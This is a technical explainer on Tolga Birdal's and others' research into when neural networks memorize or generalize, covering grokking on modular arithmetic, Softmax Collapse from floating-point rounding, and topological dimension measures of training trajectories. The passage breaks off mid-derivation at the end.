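# What Tolga Birdal's work suggests about when neural networks memorize and when they generalize

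## What does it mean for a network to memorize or to generalize, and what has Birdal studied?

Tolga Birdal is a computer scientist at Imperial College London who works on geometry, topology and computer vision. Part of that work concerns the old question of when neural networks generalize and when they memorize. A network that fits its training examples generalizes if it also gives right answers on other examples, and memorizes if it has only stored the training answers. Birdal and several co-authors have approached the question by studying the rounding of numbers inside the training calculation and the shape of the path that training follows.

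### Training and the generalization gap

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In image classification, the function takes the colour values of a picture and outputs a score for each possible label. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset for the task, contains 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, including airplanes, cats and trucks.

Training usually starts from random weights and repeats one small correction many thousands of times. A loss function measures how wrong the current outputs are on the training examples. The gradient of the loss is the direction, in the space of all weights, in which the loss rises fastest, and gradient descent takes a short step the opposite way:

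$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla L(w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the network's weights after $t$ steps, $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent, the common variant, estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. The sequence of weights $w_0, w_1, w_2, \dots$ is the training trajectory.

A network with low loss on its training set may still fail on other data, so researchers hold back some of the data as a test set. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the usual definitions. The empirical error is the share of training examples that the network misclassifies. The true risk is the probability that it misclassifies a new example from the same source. The generalization gap is the difference between the two. Researchers can't compute the true risk exactly because they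 don't know the distribution that the data come from, so they use the error on the test set to estimate it. A small gap does not guarantee good performance, since a network that guesses at random on both sets has almost no gap.

### Why counting parameters does not predict the gap

Classical learning theory ties the gap to capacity, which is roughly how flexibly a class of models can fit any labels. If the capacity is finite, a large enough training sample guarantees a small gap with high probability, and the guarantee is stronger when the capacity is smaller. A neural network's capacity grows with its number of weights, so one would expect a network with far more weights than training examples to memorize the examples and fail on the test set.

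Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested that expectation on CIFAR-10. Their Inception network had 1,649,402 parameters, about 27 per picture in the dataset. Without weight decay or artificially varied pictures, it reached 100% accuracy in training and 85.75% on the test set, a gap of about 14 points. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same network again. It still reached 100% in training, which it could only do by memorizing the labels, because they contained no pattern to learn. Test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes yields, so the gap grew to about 90 points with the same number of parameters.

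The same experiments also compared two networks trained on the same pictures with their true labels. A plainer network with three hidden layers and 1,735,178 parameters, only 5% more than Inception, also fitted the training set perfectly but scored 52.39% on the test set. The gap between training and test accuracy was therefore 48 points for the plainer network, compared with 14 for Inception.

Parameter count is a poor guide to flexibility, even in theory. Sterkenburg and his co-authors give the textbook example of the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which have a single parameter, $\alpha$, but infinite capacity, because a fast enough oscillation can match any pattern of labels on any number of suitably placed points. They also describe double descent, which Belkin and others reported in 2019. As models grow, test error falls, then rises until the model is just large enough to fit the training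 data, and then falls again.

It is still an open question what determines the size of the gap. A popular answer is that training tends to find simple weight settings among all those that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem links the simplicity of an individual model to a small gap, whereas classical theorems do link the limited capacity of a whole class of models to one. Other quantities might still explain the gap better than a parameter count does, and Birdal's work on training trajectories proposes several.

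### Scores, losses and optimizers

The raw score that a network gives to a class is a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and correct class $y$:

$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} e^{z_k}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y$$

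Suppose there are three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, and the first is correct. The probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the loss is about 0.41. The prediction is already right because the first logit is the largest, but the loss is still positive. In exact arithmetic it can never reach zero, because the exponentials of the wrong classes' logits are always positive. Training therefore keeps changing the weights after the network classifies every training example correctly, which is why its behavior can still change late in a run.

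Weight decay and Adam both modify plain gradient descent. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Adam scales the step separately for each weight, using running averages of recent gradients and of their squares. AdamW is Adam with weight decay applied as a separate operation.

### Grokking

In most training runs, accuracy on the training and test sets rises more or less together. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found small tasks on which test accuracy jumps long after training accuracy does, and they called this late jump grokking. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to fill in the tables of mathematical operations. In their best-known run, they trained it on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, while accuracy on the held-out half hardly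 improved until 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up.

Addition modulo 113 has since become a standard version of the task. The network receives two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and must give their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 and 50 make 37. There are 113² = 12,769 possible pairs. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025), the paper Birdal co-wrote on the subject, mainly uses 40% of them for training, about 5,100 pairs, and the remaining 7,660 or so for testing. Each number enters as a list of 113 digits, all 0 except for a single 1 whose position identifies the number. This coding gives the network no information about the order of the numbers, such as the fact that 5 is next to 6.

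A network can fit the training pairs either by storing 5,100 separate answers, which are useless for any other pair, or by finding a rule equivalent to addition. Training accuracy is 100% in both cases, so only accuracy on the test pairs shows which method the network has used. A random guess has a 1 in 113 chance of being right, just under 1%, and test accuracy stays near that level long after training accuracy has reached 100%.

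How long it stays there depends on the amount of data and on weight decay. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained on only 30% of the pairs, using AdamW with settings that shrink every weight by a thousandth at each step. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training set. They analyzed the trained network and found that it added numbers by composing rotations of a circle, so the late improvement did reflect a rule. The delay largely disappears with plenty of data but grows steeply as data become scarce. On a different table, Power and colleagues found that when around 25–30% of the table was used for training, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median wait by 40–50%.

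Grokking does not strictly require weight decay, since Power and colleagues produced their million-step run without it. But Prieto and colleagues found that without weight decay, their standard network never did better than chance on addition modulo 113 with 40% of the pairs. They set out to explain why weight decay, which gently shrinks the weights, should determine whether a network ever generalizes.

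These are toy problems, and Power and colleagues noted that the effect is much weaker on natural data. But Liu and others produced grokking on tasks other than arithmetic by controlling the size of the initial weights, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research. Toy problems are useful because memorization and generalization happen at different times in one network, on one dataset, so researchers can watch the change from the first to the second.

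### How computers round numbers

Prieto and colleagues trace the puzzle to the way computers store numbers. A floating-point number works like scientific notation, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the point. It can represent very large and very small numbers, but only with limited precision. The digits are binary, and the first is always 1, so the computer doesn't need to store it. Published counts of stored bits leave out this leading 1, which is why some sources list the bf16 format as having 7 bits of precision and others list 8 (*Reduced-Precision Stochastic Simulation for Mathematical Biology*, 2026).

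| Format | Total bits | Significant bits, with the leading 1 | Approximate decimal digits | Distance from 1 to the next larger number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 16 | 8 | 2 to 3 | 7.8 × 10⁻³ |
| float32 | 32 | 24 | 7 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| float64 | 64 | 53 | 16 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

The bf16 format covers about the same range of numbers as float32, but with far fewer digits of precision. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) describes it as the dominant choice for training. The grokking experiments mostly use float32 and float64.

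Rounding matters most when a program adds a small number to a large one. Under ordinary rounding, a sum slightly above 1 becomes 1 if it is less than halfway to the next number the format can represent. In float32, 1 plus 0.00000005 is therefore exactly 1, and in bf16 even 1 plus 0.003 is exactly 1. The softmax function adds exponentials whose sizes can differ enormously, so rounding can erase the small ones. This can produce what Prieto and colleagues call Softmax Collapse, a rounding error that sets the loss to exactly zero.

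### Birdal's two lines of work

Birdal came to these questions from three-dimensional computer vision. He earned a doctorate at the Technical University of Munich in 2018, with a thesis on reconstructing objects from large clouds of measured points, and then worked in Leonidas Guibas's geometry group at Stanford University. He joined Imperial in July 2022, according to the CIRCLE Group, his research group there, and is now an associate professor.

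The work on trajectories is the older of the two lines. In 2020, Umut Şimşekli, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, and colleagues linked the generalization gap to the fractal dimension of the training trajectory, which is roughly how many dimensions the path fills and can be far smaller than the number of weights. Their method needed assumptions that are hard to justify in practice. *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Birdal, Lou and colleagues, including Guibas and Şimşekli, 2021) dropped some of those assumptions by using tools from topology, the study of features such as connectedness and holes. These tools were made for clouds of points, and the weight settings a network passes through during training form such a cloud, in a space with one dimension per weight. In 2024, Rayna Andreeva, Benjamin Dupuis, Rik Sarkar, Birdal and Şimşekli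 introduced measures better suited to the separate steps of real training. The latest paper in the series, *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, again including Şimşekli and Birdal, 2026), studies the region where training ends up rather than the path itself.

In a talk at Oxford in March 2024, Birdal (2024) called memorization a "notorious hurdle" and asked whether one could assess and even guarantee a network's generalization "without any recourse to test data". The October 2024 abstract for the University of Manchester's *Topological Complexity Measures as Proxies for Generalization in Neural Networks* (2024) is slightly more modest, and presents the topological measures as proxies that correlate with the generalization gap. The 2021 paper names two practical uses: choosing training settings without a test set, and adding the measure to the loss so that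 training favours a smaller gap. A correlation might be enough for the first use, but a guarantee is much stronger and depends on whether the assumptions behind the mathematics hold for real networks.

Birdal's line of research on grokking began in 2025 with a paper by Lucas Prieto, Melih Barsbey, Pedro Mediano and Birdal, all from Imperial's Department of Computing. Prieto is the first author, and Mediano and Birdal are joint senior authors. The paper studies a failure to generalize at all and explains it through the arithmetic of the loss and the growth of the logits, without using topology. In 2026, Tuci and colleagues connected the two lines of research by applying their new measure to grokking.

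The 2025 and 2026 titles use similar phrases for different things. The "edge of numerical stability" in the 2025 title concerns rounding. The logits have grown so far apart that the computer can no longer represent the sum in the softmax correctly. The "edge of stability" in the 2026 title concerns the size of the training step, and the term comes from Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. If the loss is shaped like a simple bowl with curvature $a$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1 - \eta a$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If $a$ is 20 and $\eta$ is 0.09, the factor is −0.8, and the weights jump from side to side while getting closer to the bottom. If $\eta$ is 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and each jump is larger than the last. The boundary lies where the curvature equals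 $2/\eta$, and it would be there even if the computer made no rounding errors. Cohen and colleagues found that when they trained real networks on the full training set at each step, the greatest curvature typically rose to about this value and stayed near it, while the loss kept falling unevenly.

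## Why can rounding errors stop a network from generalizing?

Suppose a network gives three classes the logits 9, −9 and −9, and the first class is correct. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, use this example to show how a confident, correct prediction can break the loss calculation. Standard software first subtracts the largest logit from all of them, because the exponential of a number above about 88 is too big for float32. This leaves the probabilities unchanged. The shifted logits are 0, −18 and −18, so the sum in the softmax is

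$$1 + e^{-18} + e^{-18} \approx 1 + 0.00000003$$

That is less than halfway from 1 to the next float32 number, so float32 rounds it to 1. The correct class then has a computed probability of exactly 1, and the loss is exactly 0 instead of about 3 × 10⁻⁸.

Training depends on the gradient, which rounding errors damage more for some classes than for others. The gradient of the loss with respect to a class's logit is the class's probability if the class is wrong, and that probability minus 1 if it is correct.

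| | Correct class | Each wrong class | Sum over all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | −3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Standard float32 gradient | 0 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

Float32 can represent numbers as small as 10⁻³⁸, but adding a number that small to 1 gives exactly 1. This rounding error is called Softmax Collapse. The wrong classes keep their gradients because those gradients are not added to 1.

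Whether it happens depends on the logit margin, which is how far the correct logit exceeds the combined score of the others:

$$m = z_y - \log \sum_{k \neq y} e^{z_k}, \qquad p_y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

*Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Maaz, 2026) shows that in a format with $b$ significant bits, rounding removes $e^{-m}$ once it is smaller than $2^{-b}$, or equivalently once $m$ exceeds $b \ln 2$. That threshold is about 5.5 in bf16, 16.6 in float32 and 36.7 in float64. In the example, $m$ is about 17.3, which is above the thresholds for bf16 and float32. In bf16, rounding removes the term once the network assigns the right answer a probability of about 99.6%.

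Losing a gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁸ can matter once a network has memorized its training set. All its gradients are small by then, and Adam divides each step by their recent size, so even tiny gradients move the weights.

### Does learning stop when the collapse begins?

Prieto and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. After each pass through the training set, they counted the examples for which the softmax sum had collapsed. With larger training sets, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped rising when the collapse began. The collapse came later when they computed the softmax in float64, and test accuracy climbed further. It came earlier in float16. The same pattern appeared with stochastic gradient descent and an adjusted learning rate, so Adam was not the cause.

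Extra digits delay the collapse but don't prevent it. With the smallest training set, 40% of the pairs, the collapse came before the network had made any progress on the test pairs, even in float64. Smaller sets are easier to memorize, so the margins start growing sooner.

The researchers also induced the error deliberately. In a network that was on its way to generalizing, they multiplied the correct class's logit by zero at every step from epoch 6000 onwards, which removes that class's gradient. Learning stopped, much as it had in the collapsed runs. This change is cruder than rounding because it also alters the probabilities of the wrong classes and therefore their gradients.

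A third test replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly. Prieto and colleagues call the result StableMax:

$$\text{StableMax}(z_i) = \frac{s(z_i)}{\sum_j s(z_j)}, \qquad s(x) = \begin{cases} x + 1 & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ \dfrac{1}{1 - x} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

For the logits 9, −9 and −9, $s$ gives 10, 0.1 and 0.1. The correct class gets a probability of 0.98, and no term is small enough to be lost to rounding. With this loss and no weight decay, the network grokked addition modulo 113 from 40% of the pairs, a setting where it had never beaten chance before. Many earlier explanations had tied grokking to shrinking weights, but this network's weights grew substantially as it grokked, so shrinking is not necessary.

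StableMax changes the loss as well as the rounding. Prieto and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to applying an ordinary softmax to logits compressed by a logarithm. Even in exact arithmetic, a confident network therefore has a larger loss and a larger gradient than with ordinary softmax, and that alone might have helped it to generalize. The choice of remedy clearly matters, because label smoothing, which trains the network towards a probability slightly below 1, also prevented the collapse, but the network never generalized fully.

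### Why the logits keep growing

The collapse happens only when margins are very large, and Prieto and colleagues attribute such margins to what they call naïve loss minimization. For example, a three-layer network might have no bias terms (constants added at each layer) and use the common ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero. Multiplying every weight by 1.1 then scales the logits by 1.1 once per layer, or by 1.1³ = 1.331 in total. The largest logit is still the largest, so every prediction stays the same.

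The loss does change, though. In the earlier example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 gave a loss of 0.41. Multiplying them by 1.331 gives 2.66, 1.33 and 0, and the loss falls to 0.29. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, it can always lower the loss by scaling up its logits, without learning anything about the task. Nanda and colleagues had remarked in a footnote that this is the easiest way to improve the loss at that stage.

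Prieto and colleagues measured how closely real training follows this direction. Once the network fit the training set, its updates quickly lined up with the existing weights. In the output layer, the cosine of the angle between the update and the scaling direction reached 0.9, where 1 would mean pure scaling. Networks with bias terms behaved similarly, although the exact scaling argument does not hold for them.

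To test whether the scaling was responsible for the delay, they built an optimizer, ⊥Grad (read "ortho-grad"), that removes it. If $w$ is the vector of weights and $\nabla L$ the gradient, ⊥Grad subtracts the part of the gradient that points along $w$:

$$\nabla_{\perp} L = \nabla L - \left( \frac{w^{\top} \nabla L}{w^{\top} w} \right) w$$

A small enough step against the remaining part of the gradient still lowers the loss, unless that part is zero. On subtraction modulo 113, a transformer trained with ⊥Grad reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations, without weight decay and without first overfitting. On modular addition, the network also generalized faster with ⊥Grad than with the best of several weight decay settings. It memorized first and generalized later with weight decay, while with ⊥Grad its training and test accuracy reached 100% at almost the same time.

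### What weight decay does

These results suggest a simple role for weight decay, which pushes the weights in exactly the opposite direction to naïve loss minimization. At first the weights still grow, because scaling them up lowers the loss by more than it raises the weight decay penalty. Later the two effects balance, and further progress has to come from updates that change the predictions. This would explain why weight decay so reliably produces grokking, and why grokking still takes so long with it.

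Other researchers had given weight decay a more direct role in the shift to the general rule. Nanda and colleagues described a late clean-up, in which weight decay removes the memorized answers after the rule has formed. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argued that weight decay favours whichever mechanism produces large logits from small weights. Storing answers takes more weight with every new example, while a rule needs the same weight however many examples there are, so weight decay should favour the rule above some critical size of training set. They predicted, and then confirmed, that a network that had already generalized would go back to memorizing if they continued its training on a much smaller set.

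Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved a third account, which applies when weight decay is very small. The network fits the data quickly, then drifts slowly towards smaller weights through settings that fit equally well. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, reached a similar result for mean-squared error, a loss that penalizes the squared distance from a target value, and checked it on modular addition. But Boursier and colleagues' proof assumes that the weights would settle at finite values without weight decay. It explicitly excludes the case in which Softmax Collapse occurs, where a classifier can separate the training classes perfectly and its weights therefore grow without limit.

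The explanations are partly compatible. Prieto and colleagues identify an obstacle to generalization, and their working hypothesis is that gradient descent leads to generalization by default once that obstacle is removed. They don't explain why gradient descent should find a rule for addition rather than a better way to store answers. Varma and colleagues offer a reason, and their theory starts from the same tendency of cross-entropy to enlarge the logits. But the StableMax runs grokked without weight decay, so a preference imposed by weight decay can't be the whole reason.

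### Delay without rounding

Scaling the logits delays generalization, and rounding errors can prevent it. The experiments support these two claims separately. Networks with StableMax avoided softmax collapse but still generalized late, while ⊥Grad removed the delay.

*What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that the delay doesn't require rounding errors. Truong trained small networks with weight decay on addition modulo 59 and 97, and rescaled the weights after each step to hold their overall size, or norm, at a chosen value. Raising the norm by 15% made grokking take 3.4 times as long (12,600 steps instead of 3,675 for modulo 59). None of the examples collapsed at that setting, and a float64 run took about as long.

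Larger weights also produce larger logits, so Truong then kept the norm high and divided the logits by a constant before computing the loss. Restoring the logits to their original scale removed 83% of the extra delay modulo 59 and 89% modulo 97, but hardly changed the time needed to memorize the training set. With mean-squared error, a larger norm still caused a delay, but it was smaller and did not result from larger logits. Naïve loss minimization can therefore explain most of the norm's effect under cross-entropy, but not every kind of grokking.

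Rounding errors can also sometimes speed up a rise in test accuracy, as happened in one of Truong's runs. With the norm 25% above its usual value, 31% of the examples collapsed in float32, yet the network grokked after about 25,000 steps. In float64, it still had not grokked after 60,000. Truong treats the float32 result as spurious and leaves it out of the fitted curve.

### The slingshot spikes

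Rounding errors may also contribute to the slingshot mechanism, which Thilak and others described in 2022. They found that in long runs with Adam and no weight decay, the training loss stays near zero for long stretches and then suddenly spikes, often just as test accuracy jumps. Nanda and colleagues could induce such spikes by lowering the precision of the loss calculation. Prieto and colleagues suspected a link with Softmax Collapse but left the question open.

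Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) work out the link in *Grokking or Glitching?*. The output layer has one weight vector for each class. A class's logit is the dot product of its vector with the features, which are the values from the previous layer. In exact arithmetic, the gradients of the loss with respect to the logits sum to zero across classes, so gradient descent leaves the average of the class vectors unchanged. After the collapse, only the wrong classes' gradients remain, and these are positive. They push the average class vector away from the average of the features, which in turn pushes the features in the opposite direction. Under the geometric assumptions of the paper's proof, each drift strengthens the other and both grow exponentially.

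The growth eventually pushes the margin of some examples back below the threshold, and the gradient of the correct class returns all at once. By this time Adam's running average of squared gradients is tiny, so dividing by its square root produces a huge step. Liu and colleagues calculated a typical change of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per weight at the spike, compared with about 10⁻⁵ before it, and the measured changes matched. One such step returned the loss to the level of random guessing.

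Two interventions support this explanation. Computing only the loss in float64 removed the spikes, and so did subtracting the average gradient from each logit's gradient so that the gradients summed to zero again. The spikes are distinct from the edge of stability, where the step size is too large for the curvature of the loss. In a narrow network that showed both kinds of instability, float64 removed the late spikes but left the early oscillations.

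In Liu and colleagues' runs on modular division, test accuracy rose with each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 training steps without weight decay. Softmax Collapse therefore doesn't always stop learning permanently. The imbalance it leaves can push the network out of the collapsed state, and the network sometimes generalizes better afterwards.

### Repairing the gradient

In October 2026, Barron and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, removed the rounding error without changing the loss function. There are two ways to write the gradient of the correct class's logit:

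$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}} - 1 = -\frac{e^{-m}}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

The two sides are equal in exact arithmetic. Standard software uses the left side, which becomes 1 − 1 = 0 after the collapse. On the right side, the denominator may still round to 1, but the small number in the numerator stays nonzero. Barron and colleagues also compute the loss with a routine that is accurate near zero. For the logits 9, −9 and −9, the repaired gradient has the correct value of about −3 × 10⁻⁸.

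Prieto and colleagues had come close to this by accident. They noticed that a simple rewrite of one PyTorch function let networks keep learning after the loss had reached exactly zero, and attributed this to a quirk in how PyTorch computes gradients. Maaz later showed that automated tests with random inputs can find the fault in PyTorch by checking whether gradients sum to zero. The tests also revealed that the first published code for the repair returned undefined gradients for some extreme logits. Barron and colleagues corrected this mistake and report that the code used in their experiments never contained it.

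In their main comparison, they trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on half of all addition problems modulo 31. They varied the loss function and Adam's epsilon, a small constant that Adam adds to the denominator of each step to avoid dividing by zero. The table shows the average test accuracy over three to five runs.

| Loss calculation | Epsilon 10⁻⁸ | Epsilon 10⁻¹² | Epsilon 10⁻¹⁶ |
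|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, float32 | 94.3% | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Standard, float64 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| Repaired, float32 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| StableMax, float32 | 97.3% | 95.6% | 97.3% |
| Standard with gradients forced to sum to zero, float32 | 97.9% | 48.9% | 49.3% |

This removes the doubt about StableMax. The standard and repaired losses are the same function, so the difference in their results comes from rounding. StableMax is a less effective remedy as well as a less direct one. Its margins grew into the thousands, and its accuracy was lower than the repaired loss's at every epsilon. In the last row, balancing the gradients stops the spikes but doesn't restore the correct class's full gradient, so it isn't enough either.

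The gaps at epsilon 10⁻⁸ are modest, though. The standard float32 result still averaged 94.3% and varied by about 5 points from run to run. With weight decay, rounding slowed and degraded grokking on this task but did not prevent it.

The results also correct the idea that weight decay keeps a network clear of rounding errors, which Prieto and colleagues gave as one of its main roles. Whether it does depends on epsilon. If $g$ is the gradient for one weight $w$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, AdamW comes to rest when

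$$\frac{g}{|g| + \epsilon} + \lambda w = 0$$

As long as $g$ is much larger than $\epsilon$, the fraction stays close to 1 in size, so Adam's steps stay nearly full size even as the gradient shrinks. Once $g$ is much smaller than $\epsilon$, the steps shrink too, and weight decay can balance them. Since the gradient shrinks in proportion to $e^{-m}$, the margin should settle near $\log(1/\epsilon)$. For the usual $\epsilon$ of 10⁻⁸ that is 18.4, just above the float32 threshold of 16.6, so a network with ordinary settings reaches the collapse before its margin settles. With 10⁻⁷, the margin would settle at 16.1 and the network would avoid the collapse. In experiments with the repaired loss and weight decay, the margins levelled off close to these predictions.

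Prieto and colleagues found that setting epsilon too high can stop learning even before the collapse, because it swamps the small gradients that remain.

Without weight decay, the margins keep rising because nothing balances the push. Barron and colleagues tested this case on the table for $a^2 + b^2$ modulo 97, with epsilon set to 10⁻¹⁶. The standard and repaired losses gave almost the same results until test accuracy reached 61%, at around step 1,250. The margin then reached 16.6, and a spike cut accuracy to 23% in the network with the standard loss. With the repaired loss, accuracy kept rising to 85%.

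This spike did harm, but the spikes in modular division came with gains. Barron and colleagues explain the difference by what controls the size of the weights. Some networks rescale their features to a fixed size just before the output layer. In these networks, a spike can enlarge the earlier weights without changing the logits. Later steps are then smaller relative to the weights, so the spike acts like a well-timed cut in the learning rate. If weight decay already controls the weights, a spike only disrupts training. In a network with neither rescaling nor weight decay, a spike can destroy much of what the network has learned.

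The comparison on $a^2 + b^2$ is the most direct evidence that rounding errors can interrupt generalization when training uses no weight decay. But the network in that comparison had already begun to generalize, so the result doesn't show whether the repair alone would make a network generalize on addition modulo 113 with 40% of the pairs. On that task, Prieto and colleagues' network collapsed before it had learned anything that carried over to the test set.

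## Can the path of training show how well a network will generalize?

Softmax Collapse explains why some networks memorize but never generalize. Most networks do generalize to some extent, and Birdal's older work tries to estimate how well from the path their weights take during training, without a test set. Researchers record the weights over hundreds or thousands of consecutive steps late in training, when the network already fits most or all of its training data. Each step uses a different random batch, so the weights keep changing, and the recorded sets of weights form a cloud of points.

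### How many dimensions a path fills

Covering a line segment with balls half as large takes twice as many balls, and covering a square takes four times as many. The box-counting dimension is the exponent in this growth, which is 1 for the segment (2 = 2¹) and 2 for the square (4 = 2²). A jagged path can have a dimension in between.

The number of balls matters because two weight settings in the same small ball have almost the same loss on every example. A proof that the generalization gap is small along the whole path therefore has to cover only one setting per ball. Any one setting has a large gap only if the training sample is unlucky, and fewer settings give fewer chances for that to happen.

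Counting balls is impractical in a space with millions of dimensions. Birdal and colleagues instead used a theorem that the box-counting dimension of any bounded set equals its persistent homology dimension, which depends only on the distances between points. If a ball grows around each point, clusters of balls merge when they touch. The distances between the centers of the touching balls at each merger are the edge lengths of the shortest tree that joins the points. For points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, the edge lengths are 1 and 2. The lifetime sum is the sum of the edge lengths, each raised to a power α. In this example, it is 3 for α = 1 and 1 + √2, or about 2.41, for α = 0.5.

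The persistent homology dimension is the threshold value of α above which this sum stays below a fixed limit, no matter how many points one picks from the set. Birdal and colleagues estimated it by computing the sum for random samples of different sizes and plotting its logarithm against the logarithm of the sample size. If the slope is $m$, the estimate is $\alpha/(1-m)$. For points scattered over a square and α = 1, the tree's length grows with the square root of the number of points, so $m$ is 0.5 and the estimate is 2.

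Their theorem bounds the largest gap anywhere on the path $W$. For a large enough number $n$ of training examples, with probability at least $1-\gamma$,

$$\sup_{w \in W} \left|\hat{R}(w) - R(w)\right| \le 2B\sqrt{\frac{(\dim_{\mathrm{PH}} W + 1)\log^2(nL^2) + \log(7M/\gamma)}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{R}$ is the average loss on the training set, $R$ is the expected loss on new data, $B$ is the largest possible loss, $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and $M$ measures how strongly the path depends on the training data. Suppose $B$ and $L$ are 1, $n$ is 50,000, and the term with $M$ is negligible. If the dimension is 2, the gap is at most about 0.17. If we replace the dimension with the number of parameters in Zhang and colleagues' Inception network, 1,649,402, the limit is 124, which is useless because the loss never exceeds 1.

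In the experiments, the estimated dimension tended to be higher in networks with larger generalization gaps. For AlexNet, an image classifier, trained on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, Birdal and colleagues reported Kendall rank correlations of 0.933, 0.357 and 0.733 at batch sizes of 64, 100 and 128, with an average p-value of 0.0157. Kendall's coefficient compares every pair of training runs. If there are no ties, it is 1 when the run with the higher dimension always has the larger gap, and −1 when it never does. A coefficient of 0.933 means that the run with the higher dimension has the larger gap in about 97% of pairs, and 0.357 means that it does in about 68%.

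They also added the dimension of the latest 50 or so weight settings to the loss of a small network, so that training would reduce that dimension. Test accuracy rose, with the largest gains at learning rates where ordinary training went badly. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that reducing the dimension improves generalization, although the extra term may have helped by steadying training in some other way.

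### The learning rate as a common cause

The learning rate sets the length of each step, so it affects the shape of the point cloud. It also affects generalization, so the cloud's dimension might track the generalization gap only because both depend on the learning rate. Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*.

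They trained networks with every combination of six learning rates and six batch sizes. They measured the distance between weight settings using both ordinary (Euclidean) distance and a loss-based distance that Dupuis and others introduced in 2023. The loss-based distance is the average difference between two settings' losses on the training examples. The table shows rank correlations with the gap, this time Spearman's, which also run from −1 to 1.

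| Network and data | Dimension, Euclidean distance | Dimension, loss-based distance | Learning rate divided by batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers, MNIST digits | 0.67 | 0.77 | −0.95 |
| 7 layers, MNIST digits | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | −0.31 | −0.98 |
| 5 layers, house prices | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| 7 layers, house prices | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.15 |

On the image tasks, the ratio of two settings the researcher chooses before training ranks the networks by generalization better than either dimension does. On the house-price task, the ratio ranks them poorly and the dimensions do better.

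Tan and colleagues then fixed the batch size and controlled for the learning rate. For the five-layer MNIST network, the correlation with the Euclidean dimension was still 0.63 at a batch size of 32. At the five larger batch sizes it was between −0.08 and 0.22, never significantly different from zero. For the seven-layer network, the correlation stayed strong at small batch sizes (0.81 at 32) but not at large ones (0.19 at 256). On house prices, the correlation with the loss-based dimension often had the wrong sign and was as low as −0.82.

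The researchers also compared the real results with copies in which they had shuffled the values among runs with identical settings. They found no significant link between dimension and gap in 20 of 24 such tests on MNIST, but they did find one in 20 of 24 on house prices. The MNIST results don't prove that there is no link, but they give little reason to believe in a direct one.

Two further experiments changed something other than the learning rate and batch size. In the first, the researchers trained networks to memorize random labels and then continued with the correct labels, which produces networks that fit the data but generalize badly. The theory predicts that both dimensions should be higher in these networks. They were higher for AlexNet, but lower for the five-layer MNIST network and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In the second experiment, the researchers varied a network's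 width, and neither dimension followed the generalization gap. The Euclidean dimension instead followed the double descent in test accuracy.

Tan and colleagues couldn't find a pattern in when the dimension fails. They suggest that real training may violate the theorems' assumptions, or that the terms for how much the path depends on the data may outweigh the dimension. They thank Birdal for discussions. Birdal and his co-authors seem not to have published a direct reply, but two of their later papers report failures of the persistent homology dimension in their own experiments.

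### Finite paths

The 2021 theorem also has a theoretical problem. It treats training as a continuous path, whereas real training takes a finite number of steps. Any finite set of points has dimension zero, because one ball per point is always enough to cover it, however small the balls are. The dimension estimated from a real trajectory does measure some property of it, but the theorem doesn't connect that property to the generalization gap.

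Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024), in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, solved this by using the lifetime sum itself. For any α from 0 to 1, with probability at least $1-\zeta$,

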